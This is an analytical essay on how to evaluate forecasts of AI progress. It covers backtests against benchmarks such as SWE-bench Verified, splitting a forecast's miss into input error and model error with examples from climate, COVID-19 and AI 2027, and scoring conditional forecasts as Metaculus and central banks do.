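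| Benchmark | Forecast for simple agents | Forecast for the best agents |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% |

Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified in November 2025, six points below the higher forecast. With mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold, the same model solved about 74% of the problems. That is 20 points above the lower forecast, though Pimpale and co-authors had used a different scaffold. They had expected a gap of 33 points between simple agents and the best ones, but the actual gap was about 7, apparently because models had come to depend much less on the software around them.

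Flaws in the benchmark make the six-point shortfall hard to interpret. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. If those tests rejected every honest solution, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, so 87% would have been out of reach. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which can raise scores. It also matters who reported a score, and *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) records developers' own results on this benchmark separately from independent ones. The higher forecast was roughly right, and missing by six points isn't good evidence against the method.

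Anthropic reported in autumn 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of Cybench challenges when it had ten attempts at each. This is well above the forecast of 66%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because ten attempts make success more likely. Pimpale and co-authors had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they did not account for models that use more computation while answering. The warning was probably justified, given the evidence for Cybench and for simple agents.

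### When the trend itself changes speed

A forecast based on dates alone fails when progress speeds up or slows down. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tests this by extrapolating the trend in leading models' capability from the start of September 2024. The extrapolation slightly underestimated capability over the following year. The researchers chose this cut-off as a hard case because OpenAI was about to release the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Every model that later raised the record was a reasoning model.

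A fairly good result in a deliberately hard case is encouraging, but it comes from only one cut-off. The capability scale can also bring later information into the backtest, because results from new models affect the estimated difficulty of each benchmark and therefore the scores of older models. Researchers can avoid this by re-estimating the scale at the cut-off, with only the data available then.

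The miss could easily have been larger. The researchers found that progress in the same data sped up in spring 2024, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. A forecast that extrapolated the slower rate from that point would have been 0.34 units too low after one year, or a factor of about 3.5 in time horizon under the paper's conversion.

Epoch AI finds a similar contrast on its own capability index. The highest score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without this kind of reasoning. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, and growth of 6 points a year would have led to 142.6 in September 2025. The full-size o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, though part of that increase came from o1 being a larger model than o1-mini.

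The cause is less certain than these figures suggest. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration on the index to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out. The same page reports that METR's time horizons began growing faster in October. The method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also finds accelerations in 38% of simulated series that contain none.

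A forecaster who knew the new models' compute would not necessarily have done better. If the extra progress came from a better way of training, a curve fitted to earlier models would also have missed it. Knowing compute prevents errors from mispredicting compute, but not errors from a change in how much capability developers get from a given amount of it.

### A larger test with compute supplied

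Zhang and colleagues had far more data than the earlier studies, with about 5,000 existing model evaluations and over 2,000 new ones. However, many of the models are modified versions of the same base model and share its compute figure, so the number of independent cases is much smaller. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated the 98th-percentile score among models with a given amount of pre-training compute, which they call the capability boundary. It describes what a developer can achieve with good post-training rather than average performance.

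They divided the leaderboard's models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted the boundary on one period and tested it on the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This is easy to achieve, because a boundary too high for any model to exceed would have 100% of models below it, which is also within two points.

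A second measure, the pinball loss, gets worse when a boundary is too high or too low. On this measure, the compute curve was about 21% better than a flat line that ignored compute. Compute therefore helps, but much of what the curve predicts about the next three months can also be predicted from a single number, the level that the best recent models have reached.

On hard maths problems, new models exceeded the boundary too often. In a separate analysis of model size and date, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the boundary for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on these problems between the earliest and latest models. On MMLU-Pro, a mostly knowledge-based test and one of the four stable benchmarks, it rose from 15% to 52%. Developers have trained newer models of a given size on more text, so some of these gains come from extra compute. A curve fitted to compute alone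 would miss the rest, which adds up over the years even on a benchmark where it is hard to see from one quarter to the next.

The researchers also tested only within the range of compute that the earlier period had covered, to avoid extrapolating. This suits a developer who wants to know what to expect from an amount of compute that others have already used. A forecast about the largest future training runs has to go beyond that range, and the study gives no error estimate for such forecasts.

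### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison between compute and dates would, at each cut-off, fit both methods on the same models released by then and use them to forecast for the same later date. For the compute method, the researcher would first forecast how much compute the best model would use on that date, from information available at the cut-off. The date method would receive only the later date. Neither would receive a list of the models released after the cut-off.

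The researcher should then rerun the compute method with the actual compute. The change in its error would show how much accuracy a forecaster loses by having to predict compute, a figure missing from all the backtests in the table.

The compute forecast should draw on news such as announced data centres or chip orders as well as the compute trend, because extending the trend alone would only give another extrapolation over time. The researcher would have to reconstruct what news was public at each cut-off date.

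A method that uses both inputs is also worth testing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that compute and algorithmic progress have risen together, which makes their effects hard to separate in data on leading models. The paper separates them by comparing models within each Llama family. In the example with quadrupling compute, a forecaster who had separated the two effects correctly would have predicted the 8-fold growth exactly. But the estimates differ so much between families that a combined method might do no better in practice than one that uses dates alone.

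The researcher has to use the same benchmark for the fit and the test, or convert the scores. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* compares seven systems that METR measured on both its old and new task suites. Each doubling of the time horizon on the old suite corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. A correct forecast of four doublings on the old suite would look too low by a factor of about 1.8 on the new one, whether the forecaster had used compute or dates.

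Backtesting is easiest to start with open-weight models, because their compute is mostly public and anyone can run them on the same tests. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* includes seven systems with both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon, which is too few to split into a fitting group and a useful test group.

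## Separating a wrong assumption from a wrong model

Unlike a backtest, a forecast issued in advance often assumes an input value that turns out to be wrong. If the forecast misses, the error may come from the assumed input, the response curve or both, and anyone who wants to reuse the method needs to know which.

### Dividing the miss at the realised input

If the forecaster's model still exists, someone can run it again with the realised input and divide the miss into two parts:

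projection as issued − observation = input error + model error

input error = projection as issued − projection re-run with the realised input

model error = re-run projection − observation

Suppose a forecaster assumes that training compute will grow tenfold. On their curve, the time horizon grows in proportion to compute, so they project that it will also grow tenfold. Compute then grows only fourfold, while the horizon grows ninefold.

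| | Growth in time horizon | In log10 units |
|---|---|---|
| Projection as issued | 10× | 1.00 |
| Projection re-run with fourfold compute | 4× | 0.60 |
| Observation | 9× | 0.95 |

The forecast was only 0.05 too high because an input error of +0.40 nearly canceled a model error of −0.35. A forecaster who looks only at the total error will keep the curve, and if they predict compute correctly next time, the curve may give a horizon less than half as long as the real one.

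Prediction intervals can also hide the problem. The known-compute interval from the earlier example spans a factor of 2.1 each way. Around the issued forecast, it runs from 4.8× to 21×, and the observed 9× is well inside that range. Around the re-run, it runs from 1.9× to 8.4×, which excludes the observed value.

Dividing the error this way requires the model's whole response curve, because different models can give the same headline forecast. Another forecaster might also project a tenfold horizon from tenfold compute, but expect half of that growth (in log units) to come from better algorithms regardless of compute. With fourfold compute, their model would give a horizon 6.3 times as long, so the input error would be +0.20 and the model error −0.15.

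Model error also includes chance and measurement error. METR's estimate for a single AI model is usually uncertain by about a factor of two in either direction. If the observed ninefold growth is off by that much, the model error could be anywhere from −0.65 to −0.05, so this one result is weak evidence that the curve is wrong. A mistake in the compute figure doesn't change the total miss, but it shifts part of it between the error from the compute assumption and the model error.

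### Dividing it at the assumed input

Howerton and Lessler divide the miss at the assumed input instead. They compare the projection with what would have happened if the assumption had come true:

model error = projection as issued − outcome at the assumed input

input error = outcome at the assumed input − observation

In the example, this means estimating how much the horizon would have grown if compute had grown tenfold. Suppose the slope for compute is about 0.45, as Whitfill and colleagues measured. Tenfold growth is 2.5 times the actual fourfold growth, and 2.5 to the power of 0.45 is about 1.5, so the horizon's growth would have been about 1.5 times what it was, or 13.6-fold.

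| Where the miss is divided | Input error | Model error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realised input | +0.40 | −0.35 | +0.05 |
| Assumed input, if the true slope is 0.45 | +0.18 | −0.13 | +0.05 |
| Assumed input, if the true slope is 1 | +0.40 | −0.35 | +0.05 |

Both methods give the same model error if the forecaster's curve has the right slope, even if the whole curve is too low. Otherwise, the two model errors differ by the slope error times the distance between the assumed and realised inputs, which here is 0.55 × 0.40 = 0.22.

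Howerton and Lessler prefer to measure error at the assumed input because people base decisions on the scenarios modellers publish. An official deciding whether to allow a tenfold increase in compute wants to know how wrong the forecast for a tenfold increase is, even if developers later stop at fourfold. Two models can have the same error at the realised input and very different errors at the assumed one.

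This is a good argument, but nobody can observe what would have happened with different compute. For a single AI forecast, it is usually more practical to split the error by re-running the model with the realised input, which doesn't require estimating that outcome. An official who needs the split at the assumed input has to accept that it depends on such an estimate.

Howerton and Lessler also suggest adding the absolute values of the two errors, so that they still count when they cancel out. With a true slope of 0.45, that total is 0.31, more than six times the observed forecast error.

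### Three ways to estimate the error

Howerton and Lessler propose three approaches to finding the model error at the assumed input:

- Score only plausible scenarios. Evaluators pick the scenarios whose assumptions came close to reality and compare those projections directly with what happened. They have to decide how close is close enough, and there may be no such scenario.
- Infer the error distribution. Modellers re-run each model with the realised input for every location, then fit a curve relating the errors to the input. The curve gives the likely errors at the assumed inputs.
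- Estimate what would have been observed. Researchers fit a curve relating actual outcomes to realised inputs, use it to estimate the outcome at the assumed input, and compare this with the projection.

Inferring errors and estimating outcomes both require many cases with different realised inputs, such as American states with different vaccination rates.

Howerton and Lessler tested all three on a simulated epidemic in 50 locations. They generated the true outcomes from a standard epidemic model and made the projections with similar models that had slightly wrong values for how fast the disease spreads and how population structure affects the spread. Each model projected the number of infections with 30% and 50% of people vaccinated. Actual coverage in each location was a random value between the two. Because they had written the true model, they could calculate what would have happened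 at exactly 30% and 50%.

Scoring plausible scenarios gave biased estimates of the error for both levels of coverage. The researchers scored whichever scenario was closer to actual coverage, but the remaining gap hid the errors of some poor projections and made some nearly perfect ones look bad. The bias was larger where the gap was wider.

Inferring the errors recovered their distribution in 14 of 20 comparisons, each covering one model and one scenario, while estimating outcomes recovered it in 10 of 20. A distribution counted as recovered if a statistical test found no significant difference from the true one, which doesn't show that the two match. Researchers who estimated outcomes also needed to know how fast the disease spread in each location. Without that information, the estimated errors varied too much.

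These results are sobering because the simulation made the task easier than it would be in practice. The researchers measured every outcome perfectly, re-ran every model honestly, and used projection models with nearly the right structure. They also drew vaccination coverage independently of how fast the disease spread. In real life, people may get vaccinated because an outbreak is bad, and the fitted curves would then mix the effect of the vaccine with the severity of the outbreak.

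Howerton and Lessler still recommend estimating outcomes in most cases. They would infer errors where a known mechanism gives the response a shape that an ordinary statistical curve might miss. Herd immunity, for example, makes infections fall sharply once enough people are vaccinated. They advise using both methods where possible and scoring plausible scenarios only as a last resort.

### Warming per unit of forcing

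Climate scientists can check a long record of real projections. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) compared 17 projections from 1970 to 2001 with observations up to 2017 at the latest. The assumed input was radiative forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance due to greenhouse gases and other factors. It depends heavily on future emissions, which climate modellers can't be expected to predict.

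The researchers compared projected and observed warming, first over time and then per unit of forcing, without re-running the old models. If temperature responds linearly to forcing, the second comparison removes the effect of wrong assumptions about emissions.

Without the adjustment, 10 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. With it, 14 were. Five projections changed from inconsistent to consistent, and one changed the other way. Yet the average skill score was 0.69 on both measures, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no warming at all. The average stayed the same because the adjustment exposed some errors as well as excusing others:

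| Projection | Skill, warming over time | Skill, warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Manabe (1970) | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Mitchell (1970) | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Hansen and colleagues (1988), Scenario B | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen and colleagues (1988), Scenario C | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (1990) | 0.63 | 0.86 |

Hansen's Scenario B, which he called perhaps the most plausible of his three, projected about 54% too much warming. Its forcing grew 27% faster than the best estimate of what happened. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 shows that its warming per unit of forcing was about 21% too high. Wrong inputs therefore account for a little over half of the error in log units. Over a third of the rest may arise because the models give air temperatures everywhere, while the observations use water temperatures at sea, which have risen more slowly.

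Mitchell's projection had the opposite problem. Gavin Schmidt, one of the four researchers behind the evaluation, explains in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019) that Mitchell predicted the temperature rise quite accurately because he overestimated the climate's sensitivity and underestimated the forcing. Several other models from the 1970s had milder versions of these errors. They were too sensitive because they left out the time oceans take to warm up, and their forcing was too low because they left out greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide.

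Even a forecast that does well on both measures may rest on faulty reasoning. Wallace Broecker's 1975 projection scored 0.85 for warming over time and 0.72 for warming per unit of forcing. But Broecker called his analysis flawed in *When climate change predictions are right for the wrong reasons* (2017).

The adjustment fails when the response depends on the timing of the input as well as its size. Hansen's Scenario C assumed that forcing would stop growing after 2000. The oceans would still be warming in response to earlier forcing, so warming per unit of forcing would keep rising even in a perfect model. AI forecasts could have the same problem if researchers take a few years to learn how to use new compute well.

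The economist Ross McKitrick disputes the test. He argues that the forcing data drift over time in a way that temperatures don't, so a simple regression of temperature on forcing can make the estimated response look much more precise than it is. When he regressed changes in temperature on changes in forcing instead, the intervals were so wide that those for the observations ran from negative values to implausibly high ones. The models still didn't differ significantly from observations, but he concludes that the records are too short to show whether the models were right.

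McKitrick concedes that his alternative discards a lot of information, so the wide intervals may partly reflect his method. Hausfather and colleagues also have a physical reason to expect a straight line when forcing changes slowly. But McKitrick is right that failing to find a difference is weak evidence of accuracy. Two projections, from 1977 and 1981, became consistent after the adjustment although their forcing had already been within the range of estimates. The extra uncertainty about past forcing makes it easier for a projection to pass, which may explain part of the rise from 10 to 14 consistent projections.

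He also removes the effects of El Niño and the Mount Pinatubo eruption from the observations. This lowers the observed trend since 1988 from 0.20 to 0.15°C per decade, compared with 0.28°C in Scenario B. Adjusting for El Niño is fair, but Scenario B included a volcanic eruption of its own, so removing Pinatubo from the observations alone makes the comparison less fair.

In a comment under Schmidt's post, Roger Pielke Jr. says that evaluators should use whichever of Hansen's scenarios came closest to reality. He considers A and B fair comparisons and concludes that the forecasts "ran hot". His approach amounts to scoring only plausible scenarios, and it has the weakness Howerton and Lessler found in their simulation. Scenario B's forcing was close to reality, but the 27% difference still caused much of the miss.

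### Choosing plausible COVID-19 scenarios

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub was a group of research teams that projected cases, hospitalisations and deaths months ahead. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin et al., 2023) assesses the 14 rounds of projections the Hub published between February 2021 and November 2022. Each round had four scenarios, usually combining two assumptions about one factor, such as vaccine uptake, with two about another, such as how easily a new variant would spread.

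In half of the rounds, a variant that nobody had anticipated became dominant. The assumptions held for 22 weeks on average, with a median of 16, before this happened. The teams needed about five weeks to turn scenarios into published projections, so readers had less time to use the projections than these figures suggest.

The researchers excluded the weeks after an unanticipated variant took over, then chose the scenarios closest to reality in the remaining weeks. If the models were good and the researchers had chosen correctly, the projections for those scenarios should have scored best. They did in 24 of 42 comparisons (57%), with one comparison for each of three outcomes per round. In the rest, projections with worse assumptions scored better, presumably because errors cancelled out.

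The 57% is probably better than chance, since each round had four scenarios. But it's too low to justify assuming that a plausible scenario will have the most accurate projection, or that the most accurate projection had the best assumptions.

The plausible scenarios also show how large model error can be when the assumptions are roughly right. The Hub's combined 95% intervals contained only about 79% of weekly case counts, and the typical single model's intervals contained about 40%. Projections for the Delta wave were the worst, although the teams' assumptions had bracketed how easily Delta spread. Howerton and colleagues suggest this was because vaccine protection faded faster than expected and people changed their behaviour when cases fell in early summer.

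If a scenario specifies how long immune protection lasts, a wrong value is an input error, but if each team chooses its own value, it is a model error. Howerton and Lessler recommend deciding which applies when designing the scenarios, so that evaluators can't later choose the classification that makes the models look better.

Howerton and colleagues also warn that choosing scenarios afterwards can "tip the scales" in their favour. They compared the Hub's projections with ordinary forecasts made four weeks ahead. The ordinary forecasters had to allow for every possible variant and vaccination rate, while the Hub's teams projected several scenarios and the evaluators kept those whose assumptions best matched what happened. The ordinary forecasts scored better overall, but they had the large advantage of much more recent data. The warning still applies to anyone who publishes AI projections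 for 10²⁷, 10²⁸ and 10²⁹ FLOP and later compares the closest one with a forecast by someone who also had to predict compute.

### One history, several developers

There is only one history of AI, and a forecast about the most capable model produces only one result. But several developers each choose how much compute to use, and they could take the place of the 50 locations. Suppose the forecaster in the earlier example applied the same curve to three developers:

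| Developer | Growth in compute | Growth in time horizon | Re-run forecast | Model error (log10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2× | 6× | 2× | −0.48 |
| B | 4× | 9× | 4× | −0.35 |
| C | 8× | 11× | 8× | −0.14 |

The forecast is much too low for the developer whose compute grew least, and only slightly too low for the one whose compute grew most. A straight line fitted to the three errors gives an error of −0.10 at tenfold compute, which implies that the horizon would grow 12.5-fold, compared with the tenfold growth in the forecast. The forecast would therefore have been about right if its assumption had come true. Fitting a line to the horizons gives the same answer, because the forecaster's curve is also straight in log units.

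This calculation is easy, but the evidence would be poor because three developers are far fewer than 50 locations, and none of the three used as much as tenfold compute. In Howerton and Lessler's simulation, by contrast, actual coverage always fell between the two scenarios. AI forecasts often assume more compute than anyone has used before, so researchers have to extrapolate the errors as well as the forecast.

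Results from different developers aren't independent either, because developers hire each other's staff and copy each other's methods. A new training technique can therefore make the same forecast wrong for all of them at once. More successful developers can also afford more compute, so the confounding described earlier would distort the fitted line.

Model families such as Llama 3.1 avoid much of this problem, and the 13.6-fold figure above relied on them. But the slope may differ for the newest models.

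For now, AI forecasters can use data from different developers and model families to roughly estimate the forecasting model's error at the assumed input, and they should report a wide range. They have too few cases to estimate a whole distribution of errors, as epidemiologists can.

### The grading of AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario of AI progress up to the end of 2027, which AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It predicts both inputs and capabilities, so in principle someone could separate the two kinds of error. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) checks the scenario's predictions for the first year. The group estimated the pace of progress on each quantity relative to the scenario. Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as predicted.

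| Quantity | Result compared with the scenario |
|---|---|
| Compute | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |
| SWE-bench Verified | 74.5% by mid-2025, compared with 85% predicted |
| 80% time horizon | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace, depending on the trajectory used |
| Speed-up of AI software research from using AI | Behind |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | About $20 billion, compared with $18 billion predicted |
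| OpenAI's valuation | $500 billion in October 2025, compared with June in the scenario |

Seven of the 15 predictions are about compute. AI Futures Project averaged the results by category so that compute would not dominate, which gives 58% to 66%. The individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These higher figures fit the group's finding that compute was closer to the scenario than most other quantities were.

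At first sight, the forecast's inputs were about right, but capability rose less than expected. SWE-bench Verified scores rose 2.5 points from 72%, instead of the forecast 13. AI Futures Project says that most of its uncertainty about timelines comes from how much capability a given amount of compute will produce.

The size of the largest training run makes this conclusion much less secure. In early 2026, the group's best guess was that no leading company had done a substantially larger run than GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, though the group was extremely uncertain. A missing scale-up could explain much of the shortfall if SWE-bench scores depend mainly on the size of the largest run, but little of it if they depend mainly on total compute for research and training. To settle this, the group would have to say what score it would have predicted with no larger run. The published grades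 assess each prediction separately, so they don't show how much one miss contributed to another.

A forecast can also be plotted incorrectly. The time horizon has two figures because the graph that AI Futures Project published in April 2025 mistakenly did not match its own model. Progress has been at 0.66 times the pace on that graph, but 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the model. Anyone re-running a forecast should therefore first check that the original assumptions reproduce the published numbers. Otherwise, they could mistake a plotting error for an input error.

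A wrong starting point can also look like slow progress. AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* before METR published its experiment on experienced programmers, which found that they took longer when they used AI tools. The group now thinks that the speed-up in early 2025 was smaller than it had assumed, and that the speed-up in late 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for early 2025. Progress during the year was significant, but the forecast started too high. This error is separate from the assumed path for compute, and it does not necessarily mean that the forecast was wrong about how progress responds to compute.

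The result also depends on the measure used. *Checking in on AI-2027*, from autumn 2025, includes a much more favorable estimate, that progress was about one month behind the scenario.

AI Futures Project re-ran a model with different inputs to adjust its future dates. If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the rapid advance from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group expects growth in training compute and human labour to slow, and adding this to its newer model moves the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The input assumptions therefore shift the dates by roughly six months to a year. Re-running the original model for 2025 with the compute that companies actually used would separate the graded errors caused by wrong inputs from those caused by the model.

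Wrong assumptions are easier to identify in an older AI forecast, Bio Anchors. In it, Ajeya Cotra estimated in 2020 when developers could afford enough compute to train transformative AI. A retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in a reader's comment on the forum copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, finds that Cotra was close on how much developers would spend and how much compute each dollar would buy. But she expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, and he puts the real figure at 200%.

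Over five years, algorithmic improvement of 30% a year multiplies effective compute by 3.7, while improvement of 200% a year multiplies it by 243. This 65-fold difference is far larger than the errors in the other two quantities. Cotra's miss was therefore mostly an input error if the assumed input is effective compute, but a model error if it is training compute alone. In either case, the number to change when revising the forecast was the rate of algorithmic progress.

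### Hindsight in re-runs

Re-running a forecast after the event gives its author a chance to improve it. Someone who knows the outcome may adjust the model's many other settings without intending to cheat. They could also correct only the inputs that bring the forecast closer to the outcome. Suppose a forecast was 0.30 too high in log10 units. Correcting the growth in compute lowers it by 0.30, while correcting algorithmic progress raises it by 0.25. A forecaster who corrects only compute can claim that the model had no error, but correcting both inputs leaves the forecast 0.25 too high.

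Howerton and Lessler recognise that inferring the error distribution works only if modellers re-run their models without using anything they have learned since the original forecast, and that modellers may have an incentive to use it. The problem is worse for forecasts based on judgement. An expert who said in 2024 what AI would be able to do with 10²⁷ FLOP can't forget the following two years and answer again for a smaller training run.

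Their solution is to build, in advance, a simple stand-in for each model that gives its projection for any value of the input. For an AI forecast, this means publishing the response curve, or just a few points on it, with the forecast. If a forecaster publishes a fourfold horizon for threefold compute and a tenfold horizon for tenfold compute, anyone can re-run the forecast for fourfold compute without the forecaster's help. Interpolation gives a horizon about five times as long.

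Publishing the curve also reveals disagreements that a single date would hide. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* reports strong disagreement about whether time horizons will grow faster than exponentially as effective compute increases, and says this can lead to vastly different predictions. Two forecasters might predict automated coding in the same year from completely different curves. If both had published their curves, a year of unusually slow or fast compute growth would show which was closer.

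A published curve can't prevent every dispute, because the forecaster may still say, as in the GPT-5 example, that the curve was never meant to cover new training methods. Readers also need to know which other quantities the forecaster held fixed, and whether algorithmic progress is part of the curve or a separate input. For a computer model, an archived copy of the code would answer most of these questions. For expert forecasts, it's enough to ask the experts at the outset what they expect at three or four levels of compute, and to keep the answers.

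## Scoring forecasts whose condition may not be met

Experts who make forecasts for several levels of compute can get a score whichever level developers reach. But many forecasters give a probability under only one condition, such as a new law, which may never be met. If it isn't, the question is usually voided and nobody gets a score.

The forecasting website Metaculus uses this rule for questions it calls conditional pairs. *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (Metaculus, 2023) gives the example of whether the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would fall below $1 trillion by 2025. Users gave this a 56% chance if the search engine Bing reached 5% of the market by March 2024, and 44% if it didn't. If Bing doesn't reach 5% by then, Metaculus ignores the 56% and scores the 44% like any other forecast.

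This rule rewards honest forecasts as long as forecasters can't influence whether the condition is met. The 44% forecast is scored only if Bing falls short, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe is right in that case.

### What void questions hide

Honest forecasters may still put little work into unlikely conditions. If the true chance of an outcome is q and the forecaster says p, the Brier score is worse by (p − q)² on average. If the question is void unless X happens, the expected cost of the mistake falls to

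P(X) × (p − q)²

A forecast that is off by 30 percentage points adds 0.09 to the expected penalty if the condition is certain to hold, but only 0.0045 if the condition has a 5% chance of holding. Scores also accumulate slowly, since a forecaster would need about 400 questions with 5% conditions to get 20 scores.

The forecasts that can be scored overrepresent likely conditions. Suppose someone makes 90 forecasts with conditions that are 90% likely, such as "if Congress passes no licensing law this year", and 10 with conditions that are 5% likely, such as "if Congress bans large training runs". On average, 81 of the first group can be scored, but only half a forecast from the second. An official who wants advice on a ban would therefore learn almost nothing from this person's track record.

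A model that forecasts well under ordinary conditions may not do so under unusual ones. *Advances in Forecast Evaluation* (Clark and McCracken, 2011) discusses economic models that are equally accurate overall, although one is better in recessions and the other in normal times. If recessions take up 20% of the time, a model whose squared error is 4 points lower than its rival's in recessions and 1 point higher otherwise has the same average squared error. Someone who compared the two only outside recessions would pick the wrong one for forecasting during a recession.

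In Metaculus' *Conditional Cup* (2023), a 14-month tournament with about 60 planned questions, participants make two forecasts for each question, one assuming the condition is met and one assuming it is not. One of the two is always scored, so nobody can avoid a score by choosing a condition that is unlikely to hold. The other forecast still goes untested.

### Scoring the condition and the outcome together

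A tournament can also make people forecast the condition itself. The logarithmic score is convenient for this. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so it is never above zero, and higher is better. If both X and Y happen, the score splits into two terms:

log P(X and Y) = log P(X) + log P(Y | X)

Suppose a forecaster gives a new AI safety rule a 30% chance of passing. They give a serious incident a 20% chance if the rule passes and 60% if it doesn't, which makes 48% overall. There are four possible results:

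| Result | Score for the rule | Score for the incident | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule passes, incident | ln 0.3 = −1.20 | ln 0.2 = −1.61 | −2.81 |
| Rule passes, no incident | ln 0.3 = −1.20 | ln 0.8 = −0.22 | −1.43 |
| No rule, incident | ln 0.7 = −0.36 | ln 0.6 = −0.51 | −0.87 |
| No rule, no incident | ln 0.7 = −0.36 | ln 0.4 = −0.92 | −1.27 |

If the rule passes and an incident follows, this forecaster gets the worst score in the table. Someone who published only the 60% forecast for a world without the rule gets no score, even if they held the same beliefs, so voiding favours forecasters who publish less.

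Joint scoring also distinguishes between forecasters who give the same overall probability. Another person might also give the rule a 30% chance of passing, but expect an incident with 90% probability if it passes and 30% if it doesn't, perhaps because they think legislators will act only in response to danger. Their overall probability of an incident is also 48%. Metaculus gives such hidden disagreements as a reason for asking conditional questions. If the rule passes and an incident occurs, the second person's joint score is −1.31, far better than the first person's −2.81. It would take many such cases to show whose view of the relationship between the rule and incidents was better.

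An expert on AI incidents may know nothing about Congress, and a bad guess about whether the rule will pass can easily outweigh the rest of their score. Someone who gave it a 1% chance loses 4.6 points if it passes. Organisers can solve this by giving everyone the same probability for the condition, taken from a market or a separate panel. The log P(X) term is then the same for everyone, so scores differ only because of the conditional forecasts. Even without a shared probability, organisers should publish the scores for the condition and the conditional forecast separately.

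Scoring the condition and the conditional forecast separately matters more when some forecasters have inside knowledge. In *Reconsidering the Fed's Inflation Forecasting Advantage*, Guisinger, McCracken and Owyang (2022) ask how much of the Federal Reserve's advantage over private forecasters comes from knowing its own future policy. They designed tests that compare the two sides' forecasts given the same information. Employees of an AI company would have a similar advantage in forecasting whether their employer will pause training, and a joint score would count that advantage as skill.

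Publishing P(X) also helps readers who want an unconditional forecast. Faust and Leeper, in *Forecasts and Inflation Reports*, find that central banks' unconditional forecasts are very difficult to work out from the conditional ones they usually publish. They think central banks should first publish an unconditional forecast of the interest rate, then unconditional forecasts of the variables the banks are trying to influence, and then conditional forecasts. For AI, that would mean publishing a forecast of compute before any forecast that assumes a level of it.

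A yes-or-no condition represents compute poorly. For example, "the largest run passes 10²⁷ FLOP" treats runs of 1.1 × 10²⁷ and 10²⁹ FLOP the same. Metaculus lets the outcome of a conditional question be a number, but the condition must still resolve as yes or no. Joint scoring needs no threshold if the forecaster gives a probability density for compute and another for capability at each level of compute. If compute turns out to be x and capability y, the score is log f(x) + log f(y | x), and no value of x voids the question.

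### Interest-rate paths that central banks did not follow

Central banks regularly publish forecasts that assume a particular path for interest rates. For long periods, the Federal Reserve's staff assumed in their main forecast, the Greenbook, that the policy rate would stay the same (Berge, Chang and Sinha, 2019, *Evaluating the conditionality of judgmental forecasts*). The Fed often changed the rate, so a rule that voids forecasts whose condition is not met would have excluded nearly all of these forecasts.

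According to Faust and Wright (2006), in *Efficient forecast tests for conditional policy forecasts*, evaluators most often made the opposite mistake of ignoring the condition and applying standard tests. Suppose central bank staff forecast 3% inflation if the interest rate stays unchanged, but privately expect a rate rise that will bring inflation down to 2.5%. Inflation turns out to be 2.4%. A standard test would record an error of 0.6 points, although the staff's private expectation was off by only 0.1 points.

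Faust and Wright devised tests for hypothetical paths that implicitly estimate how far the assumed path was from reality and how strongly policy affects the outcome. Clark and McCracken (2015), in *Evaluating Conditional Forecasts from Vector Autoregressions*, write the regression in this form:

miss = α₀ + α₁ (unconditional forecast − conditional forecast) + α₂ (conditional forecast) + error

The miss is the outcome minus the conditional forecast. The α₁ term accounts for the effect of assuming an unusual path. In the example, the difference between the two forecasts is −0.5, which explains most of the −0.6 miss. If the forecasts make good use of the available information, α₂ should be zero, because whether a forecast is high or low shouldn't help predict the remaining miss. *Efficient forecast tests for conditional policy forecasts* applies this approach to the Greenbook and to the Bank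 of England's inflation forecasts.

Clark and McCracken themselves do not test forecasts for paths that central banks didn't follow. They show why this is hard with a two-variable model of inflation and the interest rate, in which both kinds of surprise have a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ. One quarter ahead, the conditional forecast is

unconditional forecast + ρ × (assumed rate − rate the model expected)

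The forecast's error therefore depends on both the model and the assumed rate. Because these two sources of error are hard to separate, Clark and McCracken insert the rate that the Fed actually set. They use this idealised conditioning to test whether a model can make good conditional forecasts, and they make no claim about any particular forecast that a central bank published.

Their most useful finding for AI is that a good record of unconditional forecasts doesn't guarantee good conditional ones. In one simulation, they changed the correlation between the two kinds of surprise from 0.5 to −0.5 when the test period began. Tests on the unconditional forecasts rarely detected the change. A test that compared the accuracy of conditional and unconditional forecasts detected it in about 40% to 95% of runs, depending mostly on the amount of data. A forecaster with an excellent record of predicting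 when AI capabilities will arrive could likewise be quite wrong about what would happen if compute stopped growing.

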